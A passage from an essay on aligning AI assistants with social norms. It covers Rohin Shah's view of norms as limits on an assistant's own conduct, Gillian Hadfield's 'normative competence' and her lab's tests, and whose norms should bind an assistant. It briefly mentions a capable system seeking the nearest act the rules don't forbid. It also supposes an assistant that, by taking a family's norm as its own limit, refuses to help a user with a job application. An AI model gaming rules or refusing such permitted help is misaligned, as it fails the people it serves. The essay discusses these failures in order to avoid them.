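The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has proposed using norms for a different purpose, to teach an assistant what it must not do itself. People don't tell a cleaner not to smash the vases, and a robot that sees a clean carpet should likewise infer that it mustn't track mud across it. These norms rule out some acts but leave many others open, so the robot can't learn from them what its owner wants most.

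Shah thinks norms may be easier to learn than values. People are unsure what their own values are, if they have settled ones at all, but they are fairly good at picking up the rules of a new group. An AI system that reliably followed such rules might not do everything people wanted, but it could avoid catastrophes while people remained in charge and worked out the rest. Shah also warns that a capable system pursuing a goal will look for the nearest act that the rules don't forbid, and that the rules would have to change as fast as the world does.

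Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, goes further, rejecting the idea that preferences sit in people's heads, ready for engineers to extract. In the talk *Alignment is social* (2025), Hadfield argued that a shared system for judging which acts are acceptable fundamentally shapes what is in our heads. That system includes courts, legislatures and even conversations about a colleague who left the milk out. On this view, an AI system should therefore have *normative competence*, the ability to enter an unfamiliar group and work out what its members accept.

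Hadfield doesn't think a list of principles can supply this. An image generator told not to draw only white men may apply that instruction to German soldiers of 1943. A human illustrator would know not to, or would ask whether the client was a history professor or Lin-Manuel Miranda, the creator of the musical *Hamilton*. Hadfield's laboratory has been testing whether artificial agents learn a group's rules better if they pay special attention to what its members punish. The NormGym trial in which a language model overlooked 173 unpunished breaches suggests that this would be useful.

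If Hadfield is right about where preferences come from, removing the influence of norms from a person's values is hopeless, because little would remain. But people whose values come from society can still disagree with the norms around them. Most of the men in Riyadh did, and an AI system that learned only what their community seemed to accept would have missed their disagreement.

The other difficulty is deciding whose norms should bind the assistant. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites research in which members of historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules for AI that differed from the developers'. Lena's family also has a norm and punishes people who break it. If her assistant treated that norm as a limit on its own conduct, it would refuse to help with her application.

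A designer can avoid this result by limiting the policy to norms about how the assistant treats other people. The assistant mustn't lie to Lena's in-laws or read their messages, but the rule that wives stay at home isn't about how it treats anyone. Most cases seem clear, though some aren't, as when Lena asks it to help keep her new job secret and her mother-in-law asks it directly where Lena is.
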